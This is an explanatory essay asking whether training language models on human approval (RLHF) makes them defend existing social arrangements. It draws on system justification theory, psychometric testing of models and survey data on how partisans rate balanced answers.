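# Does training language models on human approval make their answers defend the status quo?

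## What exactly is the claim, and how does approval-based training work?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers first train a model to predict text, and later train it to produce answers that people, or models standing in for people, rate above the alternatives. This later stage is approval-based training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some critics suspect that this training biases chatbots in favour of existing social arrangements. They think raters prefer answers that offend nobody and give both sides, so models learn to produce such answers, which make present laws and institutions look fairer or more settled than the arguments warrant. The critics' vocabulary comes from system justification theory, which social psychologists use to explain why people defend the social order they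 live under.

### Balance, centrism, status quo bias and system justification

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is fair that some people inherit large fortunes. The user lives in a country where parents may leave most of their wealth to their children and the state taxes it lightly. The chatbot could criticise the arrangement:

> No. Heirs have done nothing to earn the money, and it buys them schooling, housing and influence that other people's children cannot get. If equal opportunity matters, governments should tax large inheritances heavily.

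It could defend the arrangement:

> Yes. The money belonged to the parents, who could have spent it, and giving it to their children wrongs nobody. Providing for a family is one of the better reasons people have to work and save. Governments should leave bequests alone, much as they do now.

Or it could lay out both cases:

> People disagree about this. Critics point out that heirs did not earn the money and that it gives some children a head start. Defenders reply that owners may give away what is theirs, and that people save more when they can provide for their families. Much depends on how one weighs opportunity against property and family.

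A balanced answer sets out opposing positions on a contested question and gives no verdict. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model write balanced answers on American political issues in a strict format, with one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports on a study by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, in which neutral answers often used words such as "complex", "careful" and "sides".

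In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) distinguish a balanced answer, which presents all reasonable viewpoints, from refusal, where the model declines to respond, and avoidance, where it offers something related but doesn't address the question. A chatbot that answered the inheritance question by stating the current tax rate would be avoiding it. Even that answer may not be neutral. Fisher and colleagues use the example of a school budget to show that readers can take a bare statement of the current figure as an endorsement of it.

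Centrism means taking positions near the middle of a country's party spectrum. A centrist answer still gives a verdict, such as "Large inheritances are fair as long as the state takes a moderate share," which would be centrist in many countries. Fisher and colleagues treat moderate views as a political position like any other, so in their view no point on the spectrum is neutral. The centrist position can also differ from current law. For example, if the main parties of left and right both want to close a loophole that lets the largest estates escape tax, the centrist position is to close it.

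Status quo bias is favouring an option because it already exists, regardless of its merits. A single answer can't reveal this bias. The defence of inheritance above, for example, rests on property and family, and someone who cares about those would defend bequests just as firmly in a country that confiscated them. Detecting the bias requires changing the facts and asking again. In this case, one could tell the chatbot that the state has for decades taken everything above a modest sum from each estate, and see whether it now recommends keeping that rule.

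In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a related check on human reasoning. Someone who thinks that raising the inheritance tax would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present rate is the best one. There may be a good reason, such as that families plan around the law and changing it would disrupt those plans. Bostrom and Ord accept that a preference for the status quo is sometimes justified.

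System justification is people's tendency to defend existing social, economic and political arrangements as fair and legitimate, even at a cost to themselves or their group. An example would be a tenant who has no prospect of inheriting anything but insists that heirs deserve their fortunes. A language model has no such stake, and researchers can study its answers without settling whether it has motives. They can look for system-justifying outputs, meaning answers that present an arrangement as fairer, more legitimate or less changeable than the model would present it if a different arrangement were in place.

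Defending the status quo overlaps with status quo bias, but the two are different. People who leave their savings in the same fund for years show status quo bias, although nobody's legitimacy is at issue. Conversely, a chatbot might recommend a slightly higher inheritance tax, which departs from the status quo, and still describe private fortunes as the natural order of things.

Whether the balanced answer on inheritance is a system-justifying output depends on what the same model would write if large fortunes passed to the state by law, so the wording alone cannot settle it. If the model would still set out both sides, its balance is even-handed. But if it would then call private inheritance plainly unfair, its balanced answer favors private inheritance for being the existing arrangement.

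### How a base model becomes a chatbot

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given some words, it continues them with text that might plausibly come next in the books, articles and web pages it learned from. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model named George W. Bush and then continued with scraps of web text, including mentions of a governor, a senator and an executive order. Given the question about inheritance, a base model may produce an essay, an argument between forum users or a list of further questions. Its training text contains many versions of all three answers above, and which one it produces depends heavily on the preceding words.

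OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for turning such a model into an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. Some prompts came from the contractors themselves and others from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained the model to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. After this training, the model could answer a question instead of just continuing it.

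Next, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking yielded pairs with a winner and a loser. These pairs record the choices of a rater, meaning anyone who compares or scores model answers, but not the reasons for them. If a rater places the balanced answer on inheritance above the critical one, the training data show that order but not whether the rater admired the answer's fairness, tone or length.

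Raters cannot judge every answer during training, so the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. Given a prompt and an answer, the reward model produces a single score, and it is trained to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones. In the final stage, the chatbot writes answers to a large set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each answer as a whole. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to the version that learned from the example answers. Without it, the chatbot could drift towards answers that score well but that raters would dislike, because the reward model only approximates their judgement.

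The score predicts whether the people hired to evaluate answers would approve of an answer. Nothing in this procedure checks whether large inheritances are fair. Ouyang and colleagues say the result is fitted to the stated preferences of their contractors and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values. They chose contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. When the contractors evaluated answers, they also recorded whether each one expressed an opinion or a moral judgement.

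The contractors worked from 16 pages of written instructions, according to *Autocompleting inequality* (Zajko, 2025), a study of how companies adjust chatbots' treatment of social groups. Instructions never cover every case, and Zajko, drawing on earlier research into outsourced data work, describes raters filling the gaps by guessing what the client would want. So the preferences used to train the reward model reflect both the raters' own taste and their guesses about the client's.

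Developers have since changed this method in several ways. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. Other methods use a language model instead of a person to compare answers, often under written principles, as in the Constitutional AI method that Anthropic uses for its Claude models. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process, which also includes rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. For questions that a program cannot check, such as whether inheritance is fair, developers still have to rely on somebody's approval or on a rule about how to answer.

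### The claim in five steps

Harrison and Zajko have both published versions of the claim. Harrison warns that models which veer towards neutrality could "inadvertently reinforce the status quo", and counts this as a kind of slant. Zajko's argument is more developed and is based largely on documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published about their training. Zajko argues that companies steer chatbots towards a liberal idea of equality, meaning neutral treatment of individuals and groups, and away from radical alternatives that would fit less well with business. Zajko adds that developers' concerns about bias usually leave out economic class, which is hard to avoid in a question about inheritance.

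Neither version is quite the claim about approval. Hall's team got neutral answers by instructing the models in the prompt, without any new training. Zajko focuses mainly on commercial interests, treating raters as the people who carry them out, and grants that ChatGPT can present arguments for socialism as well as for capitalism. Approval-based training makes chatbots systematically defend the status quo only if five things are true, and any of them could be false.

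1. Raters prefer inoffensive, balanced answers. Shown the three answers on inheritance, they would choose the balanced one more often than either verdict. They might instead choose whichever verdict they already share. Or they might reward good manners and care little about balance, in which case a courteous attack on inherited wealth would do as well as a survey of both sides. Developers sometimes write the taste for good manners into the task. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, criticise a Constitutional AI prompt that equates the less harmful answer with what a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. They object that these virtues can conflict, and that the prompt's designers gave no argument that following them reduces harm.

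2. Training amplifies that preference. If raters choose the balanced answer in 60 comparisons out of 100, and the trained model then gives it 60 times out of 100, training has only passed the preference on. Amplification would mean that the model gives it 90 times, or nearly always. This will not happen if the reward model fails to register the preference, or if the penalty for drifting keeps the chatbot close to where it started.

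3. Balanced, inoffensive answers favour existing arrangements. The balanced answer on inheritance recommends nothing, and if nobody acts, the law stays as it is. Fisher and colleagues argue along these lines that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. Yet a reader who had never doubted inheritance meets the case against it in that same answer, and may come away less sure than before. Leaving a law in place also falls short of presenting it as fair, which is what a system-justifying output has to do.

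4. The effect holds across topics, users and countries. The word "systematically" requires this much. A soft answer about inheritance proves little unless the same tendency turns up on policing or rents, and for users whose politics differ. Countries make the hardest test, because their arrangements differ. A chatbot that recommended light inheritance taxes everywhere would be defending the law in one country and attacking it in another, and a fixed opinion of that sort is no loyalty to the status quo.

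5. Approval-based training causes the effect. A base model might already lean towards existing arrangements because the text it learned from does, and example answers can teach balance before any rater compares anything. A company may also simply require balance. Under the grading standards in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which senior experts modelled on the editorial norms of government agencies, political institutions and news organisations, a question about what should be done calls for a balanced presentation without steering. The standards come with an acknowledgement that other definitions of neutrality are possible. A developer that enforced them would get balanced answers even if its raters, left to themselves, would have preferred verdicts, and recruiting different raters would then change very little.

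## What is system justification, and can its scales be used on a language model?

The word "justify" in the claim comes from research on people. In 1994 the social psychologists John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji tried to explain why members of disadvantaged groups sometimes accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves. Theories of the time were better at explaining why people favour their own group than why a poor man would think the rich are cleverer than he is. Jost and Banaji proposed that people also tend to defend the social order as a whole, including the parts that hurt them.

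Psychologists have since written questionnaires to measure this tendency. Researchers could test the claim about chatbots by giving a model one of these questionnaires before and after approval-based training and seeing whether its score rises. But psychologists wrote the questionnaires for people, who have a place in society and feelings about it, so a model's score may mean something quite different.

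### What people defend, and why

Jost and Banaji distinguished system justification from ego justification (defending one's own interests and self-esteem) and group justification (defending the groups one belongs to).

An heir to a fortune can easily think well of himself, his class and his country at once. If inheritance is fair, he is entitled to his money, his class is entitled to its position, and his country is just. For a tenant who expects to inherit nothing, these views conflict, because the fairer the system looks, the more the tenant's own poverty looks deserved. Jost (2019), in *A quarter century of system justification theory*, reports that this conflict shows up in people's wellbeing. People who justify the system more tend to have higher self-esteem if their group is advantaged, but lower self-esteem and more depression if it is disadvantaged.

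The tenant might even think better of heirs than of other tenants, which psychologists call outgroup favouritism. Much of the evidence comes from the Implicit Association Test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures together. According to Jost, often 40 or 50 per cent of a disadvantaged group, and sometimes more, show an implicit preference for a more advantaged group. Poor people have shown this preference for the rich, and many gay people for straight people. These quick associations may partly reflect what people know their society values rather than what they believe. Still, in several of the studies Jost cites, people with a stronger preference for the more advantaged group also scored higher on measures of system justification.

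One early explanation for why people defend arrangements that hurt them was that doing so makes them feel better, which psychologists call the palliative effect. In an experiment by Wakslak and colleagues (2007), some participants read rags-to-riches stories in which anyone could succeed by trying hard. They felt less distress and less moral outrage than a control group, and were less willing to volunteer or give money to help the disadvantaged. In a German experiment, young women who read flattering, "benevolent" justifications of sexism felt better and were less willing to take collective action on behalf of women.

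The comfort a belief brings can't by itself explain why people hold it, as the social theorist Jon Elster pointed out about illusions in general. Jost accepts the objection, so later versions of the theory start from three kinds of need: epistemic needs for certainty, existential needs for safety, and relational needs to get along with others and share their view of the world. Campaigning to abolish inheritance puts all three at risk, because nobody knows quite what would replace inheritance, the campaign may bring trouble, and relatives may stop speaking to the campaigner.

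Jost cites experiments in which distraction, time pressure and alcohol made people's attitudes more conservative and system-justifying. Reminders of terrorist attacks have had similar effects, as has social exclusion in some studies. Jost also lists 38 experiments, published between 2005 and 2017, on how people react to criticism of the system. Participants typically read that their society was deteriorating and then defended it more strongly in some way. People also view arrangements more favourably when they seem inescapable or old. Americans of both main parties judged Donald Trump's election more favourably a week after his inauguration than a week before it. In another study, people supported the Indian caste system more when told it was ancient than when told it was fairly recent.

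These findings apply most directly to the raters, who have the same needs for certainty and agreement as anyone else and may be comparing answers in a hurry. If an answer that makes society look fair is also more comfortable to read, a rater may prefer it without noticing why, and the reward model will learn that preference. So the theory could help to explain system-justifying outputs even if the language model has no needs. This is only a hypothesis, since the experiments measured people's attitudes and behaviour, not how they choose between two chatbot answers.

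### Is there a motive to defend the system?

Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears are persistent critics of the theory. They accept that disadvantaged people sometimes defend the system, but doubt that a special motive leads them to do so. In *Addressing Evidential and Theoretical Inconsistencies in System-Justification Theory* (2018), they call the evidence for the motive mixed and offer an alternative, the social identity model of system attitudes. It builds on social identity theory, in which people get part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to and so want those groups to do well.

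On this account, the tenant has several ordinary reasons to speak well of the system. He may just be reporting the fact that heirs have more money and status than he does. He may be defending his country, a group that includes both him and the heirs. Or he may hope that people like him will get ahead under the present rules.

Jost disputes each explanation. He argues that people can recognise a difference in status without accepting it as fair. Rubin and Miles Hewstone had compared the disadvantaged to a football team that admits it has lost. Jost answers that a team admits defeat only if it accepts the rules and the referee, and otherwise complains of cheating. On hope, he cites a small, nationally representative survey of low-income Americans. Only 24 per cent thought they might become rich one day, while 47 per cent did not, and those who did scored no higher on general system justification.

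National loyalty is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Jost himself cites Shayo (2009), who found that poor people identify more strongly with their nation than rich people do, and that people who identify with the nation are less favourable to redistribution, roughly as the critics would predict. Jost replies that this does not explain why poor people identify with a group that includes the rich, and that minorities who accept the system often suffer anxiety and depression as a result, which self-interest does not easily explain.

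The debate continued in 2023. In *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)*, Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues set out several ways in which group loyalties could lead disadvantaged people to justify the system without a separate motive to do so. Jost, Bertin and colleagues (2023) objected that most of these explanations assume people already see the system as legitimate and stable, which is much of what needs explaining. In *Social identity explanations of system justification*, Rubin and colleagues replied that they distinguish between seeing a difference in status and seeing it as legitimate, and that their model allows for the influence of politics, culture and ideology.

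According to Owuamalam, Rubin and Spears (2016), Jost and Banaji held that the motive to justify the system is stronger in people the system disadvantages. Jost and colleagues explored a similar idea in 2003, drawing on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and experiences clash. They reasoned that those who suffer most under an arrangement should have the greatest need to believe in it. Consistent with this idea, some American opinion surveys found that certain disadvantaged groups trusted the government more than others did.

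Mark Brandt (2013) then looked for the pattern more widely, including by gender and education. He found few differences between high- and low-status groups in their trust in government and other institutions. Jost quotes him as saying that the earlier finding might be "a random event without need of a theoretical explanation". Jost replies that he never expected disadvantaged people to be the system's usual defenders, and the 2003 article does include that caveat. He adds that Brandt's results are just as much a problem for theories of self-interest, which imply that people who benefit from a system should trust it more.

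Brandt's results give little reason to expect that the worst-off will defend the system most. It is still puzzling that people who do badly under an arrangement often support it about as much as those who do well. The two camps agree that this happens but disagree about why. Neither explanation applies easily to a chatbot, because nobody has shown that a model needs reassurance, and a model belongs to no nation or class. If chatbots do produce system-justifying outputs, something else has to explain them, and approval-based training is one candidate.

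### The scales and how to score them

Aaron Kay and Jost published the general system justification scale in 2003. It has eight statements about society as a whole, such as "Everyone has a fair shot at wealth and happiness". People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree). Two of the statements criticise society, including "Our society is getting worse every year". Researchers reverse the answers to these two, so that 9 becomes 1, and then average all eight. A high average means the respondent thinks society is broadly fair and works as it should.

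Two other scales cover the economy and gender relations. Jost and Erik Thompson published the economic scale in 2000. It has 17 items, including "Social class differences reflect differences in the natural order of things". Jost and Kay published the gender scale in 2005. It adapts the eight items of the general scale, and one now reads "In general, relations between men and women are fair". Answers on both scales range from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

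Even among people, a group can score higher on some items and lower on others. In a large internet survey that Jost describes, religious people agreed more than non-religious people that society was getting worse every year, yet scored higher on the other seven general items. Someone can think a country is fair and also in decline.

The score on the general scale can also rise just because a respondent agrees more with every item, since only two of the eight items are reversed. A respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 5. One who answers 7 to everything scores (6 × 7 + 2 × 3) ÷ 8 = 6, because the reversed items count as 3, even though this respondent has agreed both that everyone has a fair shot and that society is getting worse. In general, a respondent who gives the same answer *a* to every item scores 2.5 + *a*/2, so raising every answer by one point adds half a point to the score.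 If approval-based training made a model more inclined to agree with any statement, its score could rise from 5 to 6 without any change in what it wrote about society. A scale with four reversed items out of eight would not have this problem, because a respondent who gave the same answer to every item would always score 5.

A score of 5, the midpoint, is also hard to interpret. Suppose a base model trained on many angry forum posts averages 3.5 on the scale, and further training turns it into a cautious chatbot that always picks the midpoint. The 1.5-point rise looks like strong support for the claim, but the model has only stopped taking sides. If the base model had instead been trained on patriotic speeches and averaged 6.5, the same chatbot would appear to have become more critical of the status quo. Whether balanced answers defend existing arrangements is part of the dispute, and the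 general scale would record a shift to balanced answers as a change of opinion.

People answer the scale's questions about the country they live in, but a model needs the prompt to name one. A high score for that country doesn't necessarily show bias, because the country might be fair. A single score also can't show what the model would say if the country had different arrangements.

### What would a model's score mean?

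When a person scores 7 on the general scale, psychologists can connect that score to other facts about people like them, such as how much inequality distresses them or whether they would join a protest. Psychologists also have evidence about motives. Jost lists five kinds of evidence, including signs of self-deception, defensive reactions to criticism, and willingness to put effort into upholding the system. It's unclear what most of these would look like in a language model.

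*Justice After Identity* (2026), an essay on what models could contribute to arguments about justice, notes that a model has no childhood or inherited wealth and suffers nothing when taxes rise or jobs disappear. The essay leaves open whether a model would therefore discuss such questions calmly or only recite "the universalistic language rewarded during post-training". Post-training is everything developers do to a model after the base stage, including training on human approval, so the second possibility is close to the claim about approval.

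Some experiments find that models behave as if they had human motives. *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted its stated opinions after writing persuasive essays about the Russian president. Psychologists attribute similar shifts in people to the discomfort of having argued for something they did not believe. A model may shift without any discomfort, because if its essay is still in the conversation, an opinion that matches the essay is a likely continuation of the text.

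It therefore makes more sense to judge what models write than to look for a motive behind it. An answer that describes heirs as deserving affects readers the same way whether it comes from a need for reassurance or from training on newspaper editorials.

The theory's predictions about when people justify a system, for example after someone has criticised the government, depend on human motives. If researchers set those motives aside, they have no reason to assume that the predictions hold for models, and they have to test each one. The word "justification" can still be defended, because Jost accepts that people sometimes justify a system passively and without knowing it, and using the term "system-justifying output" requires even fewer assumptions.

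### Why questionnaires mislead on models

A model's questionnaire answers are outputs too, so judging outputs does not rule out the scales. But those answers may be a poor guide to the rest of what the model writes. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models well-known tests of sexism, racism and morality, then ordinary tasks in which the same attitudes might show. The sexism task was to write reference letters for men and women, and the racism task was to recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users who were moving house.

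The test scores related to one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. But the scores did not match the models' behaviour, and for sexism and racism, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters that praised women for being warm and generous, wording that can count against female candidates. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger the caution a model learned in training, while a request for a letter does not.

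The same could easily happen with system justification. A chatbot might strongly disagree on a questionnaire that everyone has a fair shot at wealth, because training taught it that this is the careful answer. But when a nurse asks how to manage on low pay, it might suggest budgeting and extra shifts without mentioning that nurses elsewhere have negotiated better pay. Its answers to thousands of questions like hers would be more relevant evidence for or against the claim than its questionnaire responses.

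The order and format of the answer options also affect a model's answers. When Jung and colleagues listed the options in reverse order, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer to only 28 per cent of the racism items, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to only 19 per cent of the sexism items. Röttger and colleagues (2024) had already found that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they could write freely than when they had to pick an option. Rewording the statements had less effect. Most of the models Jung and colleagues tested were about as consistent across rewordings as a comparison group of 150 Americans.

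Another problem is that models, like people, tend to give socially desirable answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave several models a standard personality questionnaire. As the number of questions in a single prompt grew, GPT-4's answers moved towards the socially desirable end of the scales. The other models' answers also shifted this way, and the shift was larger in bigger and newer models. The researchers think the models detect that they are being evaluated. It isn't clear which way this bias would move answers on a system justification scale, because agreeing that one's country is fair may be desirable at a citizenship ceremony but not in a sociology seminar.

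Small cues of approval can also affect a model's answers. *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models* (2025) tested this by telling models how many of five peers had agreed with their earlier answers. When most had agreed, nearly all the models expressed slightly more egalitarian views than before. Llama 3.3 70B's score, for instance, rose from 4.39 to 4.58.

Even a model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words, can affect its score. In *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024), the model's average score on a sexism questionnaire rose from 2.22 at the lowest temperature to 3.12 at the highest tested. There is no obvious reason for more randomness to make answers more sexist rather than just more varied. The paper's tentative explanation is that a higher temperature lets through answers that the developers had trained the model to avoid. If so,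 the low score partly measures how GPT-4 learned to handle questions about sexism.

### What researchers have tried so far

Several studies have given models scales closely related to the system justification scales. The broadest, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026), gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models. The questionnaires included scales for belief in a just world, sexism, and social dominance orientation (a preference for hierarchy between groups), but none of the three system justification scales.

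Their main finding is a reason for caution about all such scores. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variation between models across the 45 questionnaires, which cover subjects as different as anxiety, empathy and mindfulness. The researchers found that this dimension partly reflects how readily a model attributes feelings and experiences to itself, and partly how far its answers lean towards what is socially desirable. Two models could therefore differ on a just-world scale mainly because one more readily answers as if it were a person. Even closely related models can score very differently on this dimension. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.34, the lowest in a group whose highest score was 8.05.

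No published study seems to have given a system justification scale to any language model, let alone to both a base model and its approval-trained version. In related work, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) includes a six-item just-world scale, but it uses the models to simulate human participants, so their answers are predictions about people. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions, but it measures the tone of what they write about social groups.

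Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) come closest to such a comparison in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*. They gave an 18-item questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive to the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and to the chat version that Meta built from it. The base model's answers fell within the normal human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the fourth. The chat version described the world as clearly less good, less safe and less alive.

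This is the opposite of what one would expect if approval taught models to reassure people about everything, but it is only weak evidence against the claim, because someone who thinks the world is dangerous may still think the tax system is fair. Meta's training combined example answers, human preferences and safety training, and the researchers compared only one pair of models, so they couldn't tell which of these made the difference. They suspect safety training, because a model that learns to look for harm in users' requests may come to describe a more harmful world.

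Lopez-Sola and colleagues also asked eight chat models a question similar to an item from the general scale. It offered three descriptions of how political and economic systems distribute power and resources: they mostly produce fair outcomes and reward merit, they are systematically unfair, or there is no pattern. All eight models chose "unfair", which counts against the simple view that chatbots defend the social order. But the researchers did not ask the base model this question, so we don't know whether training changed the answer. A model could also condemn political systems in general while treating each particular law as reasonable.

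This study is in one respect more encouraging about questionnaires than the work of Jung and colleagues, because the eight models' scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded all 18 items. Recent models may therefore be steady enough to measure. But a single sentence in the prompt could still shift their answers on the broader survey. For example, "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards approving of hierarchical authority.

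### A test across training stages

A scale could still help test the claim if researchers used it to compare three versions of the same model: the base model, the model after it has learned from example answers, and the model after approval-based training. As a control, they could repeat the last stage on a fourth version, randomly shuffling which answers in the preference data are marked as preferred or rejected. This would separate the effect of the raters' preferences from the effect of extra training.

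The researchers should give all four versions each question as a plain transcript between a user and an assistant, so that the format cannot be the cause of any difference between them. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used this format for their base model because base models do not reliably follow instructions. They also ran it 20 times instead of 10, because its answers varied more. The researchers should also pair each of the eight statements with its opposite, so that a tendency to agree cancels out, and present the answer options in both orders. They should count midpoint answers and refusals separately, so that they do not mistake a model that stops giving verdicts for one whose verdicts have changed.

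The most important change would be to vary the society. Half the prompts could describe a country where people inherit freely, and half a country where the state takes large estates. In both, the model would rate private inheritance for fairness on the nine-point scale. What matters is the gap between the two ratings. These figures are invented to show how it would work:

| Version of the model | Rating where private inheritance is the law | Rating where the state takes large estates | Gap |
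|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 5.8 | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| After approval training, if the claim is right | 6.4 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| After approval training, if only its opinion has changed | 6.4 | 6.1 | 0.3 |

In the last two rows, the model rates private inheritance 6.4 where it is the law, so an ordinary questionnaire would not distinguish them. Only in the middle row has training made the model favour inheritance because it is the existing arrangement. In the bottom row, training has raised the model's rating of inheritance in general, and the rating would be just as high in a country that had abolished it. The control version should show no growth in the gap between the ratings for the two kinds of country.

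Because ratings predict behaviour so poorly, the same prompts should also include ordinary requests, such as help with a will or an explanation of the inheritance law for a school essay. Judges who didn't know which version of the model had written an answer would rate how fair, legitimate and changeable the answer made the law appear, and note separately whether it gave a verdict. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) took a similar approach, using three language models to rate a chatbot's behaviour in 838 conversations on eight items first tested with human judges. In a test of system justification, some of the judges should be people with different politics and from different countries, because language models trained on human approval might share the bias they were supposed to detect.

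## Do raters prefer balanced and inoffensive answers?

Approval-based training can teach a model to give balanced answers only if raters reward balance, because they like it or because they were told to. Large American surveys suggest people approve of balanced answers to political questions, though they slightly prefer answers that take their own side. Researchers know less about paid raters, whose choices also depend on the instructions they receive.

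### How people rate balanced and one-sided answers

Stray and colleagues ran the most detailed of these surveys and called the dataset PARETO. They recruited 7,434 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and aimed for roughly equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. They chose 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit, some neutral and some strongly slanted towards one side.

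They then collected 1,600 answers, eight to each question. Five of the eight were default answers, which GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick wrote with minimal instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for the policy and one against it, then condensed the two into a balanced answer that gave each side equal space.

Each participant saw four issues. For each one, they stated their own position, then read one answer without knowing which model wrote it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about the answer, including "I approve of this AI response". This produced 208,152 ratings across all seven statements. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing and 0.75 means agreeing.

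Stray and colleagues wanted a definition of political neutrality that a survey could test, so they call an answer neutral if it achieves maximum equal approval. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the average approval that an answer gets from the two sides of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. An answer that both sides disliked equally would have a gap of zero, but it would not be on the frontier.

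Averaged over the 20 issues, approval looked like this:

| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
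| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

Both sides approved of Grok's default answers about equally, but both approved of the balanced answers more. The balanced answers achieved maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than three. The two sides' approval of the balanced answers differed by less than 5 per cent on average.

People still liked their own side's answer best. On average, their approval of the balanced answer was less than 10 per cent lower, or about a quarter of one step on the five-point scale. Their approval of an answer that argued for the other side was much lower.

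So the answer that a group of raters approves of most depends on who is in the group. If half are on each side, both one-sided answers average 0.61 and the balanced answer averages 0.685. Each conservative rates the conservative answer 0.06 higher than the balanced one, and each liberal rates it 0.21 lower, so the conservative answer has the higher average once about 78 per cent of the group is conservative. The same threshold applies to the liberal answer in a mostly liberal group. A small team of contractors with similar backgrounds could be that lopsided on some issues.

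This calculation includes how strongly people approve, but training usually relies on comparisons, which record only which answer a rater preferred. Suppose 50 conservatives and 50 liberals compare the balanced answer with the conservative one. If every conservative narrowly prefers the conservative answer and every liberal strongly prefers the balanced one, the two answers tie. In practice some conservatives would probably choose the balanced answer, but PARETO can't show how many, because each participant read only one answer per issue. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among raters, comparisons also tend to favour assertive answers, which would put balanced ones at a disadvantage.

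People also strongly objected to balance on some issues, which the averages don't show. When participants got the balanced answer instead of their own side's, approval fell by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 per cent among liberals on cutting police budgets. Stray and colleagues think these participants objected to seeing the other side included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

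Participants also explained what they liked and disliked, and a language model sorted their reasons. Among those who liked a balanced answer, 66 per cent praised its balance and 88 per cent its respectful, neutral tone. But 78 per cent of those who liked a one-sided answer also praised its tone. People seem to value courtesy whether or not an answer takes a side, so a polite attack on inherited wealth might do well with raters who agree with it. Some also liked directness, including one who praised Grok's answer on gun control for not trying to "sugar-coat" its position.

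Conservatives liked all five default answers less than the balanced answer, and liberals liked four of the five more than conservatives did. If training had simply taught chatbots to write what Americans on both sides approve of, the default answers should have scored more like the balanced ones. Either the companies' raters had different tastes from these participants, or other parts of training mattered more.

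### Asking a model to be neutral

A year earlier, Andrew Hall had run a survey of similar size with the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Participants compared answers from unnamed models and judged whether the answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Supporters of both parties thought nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats.

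The researchers also tested instructing models to be neutral. Harrison gives the example of whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Without the instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that the penalty should be abolished because human life is always valuable, which readers saw as left-leaning. In its neutral answer, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and wrote that the states remained divided. Readers found neutral answers less biased and of higher quality, trusted them more, and were more willing to consider using the models that wrote them.

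Raters may not have been rewarding balance itself. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant mostly among Republicans, who had seen the most slant to begin with. For them, a more neutral answer was also closer to their own views. Their interest in using the models again increased modestly.

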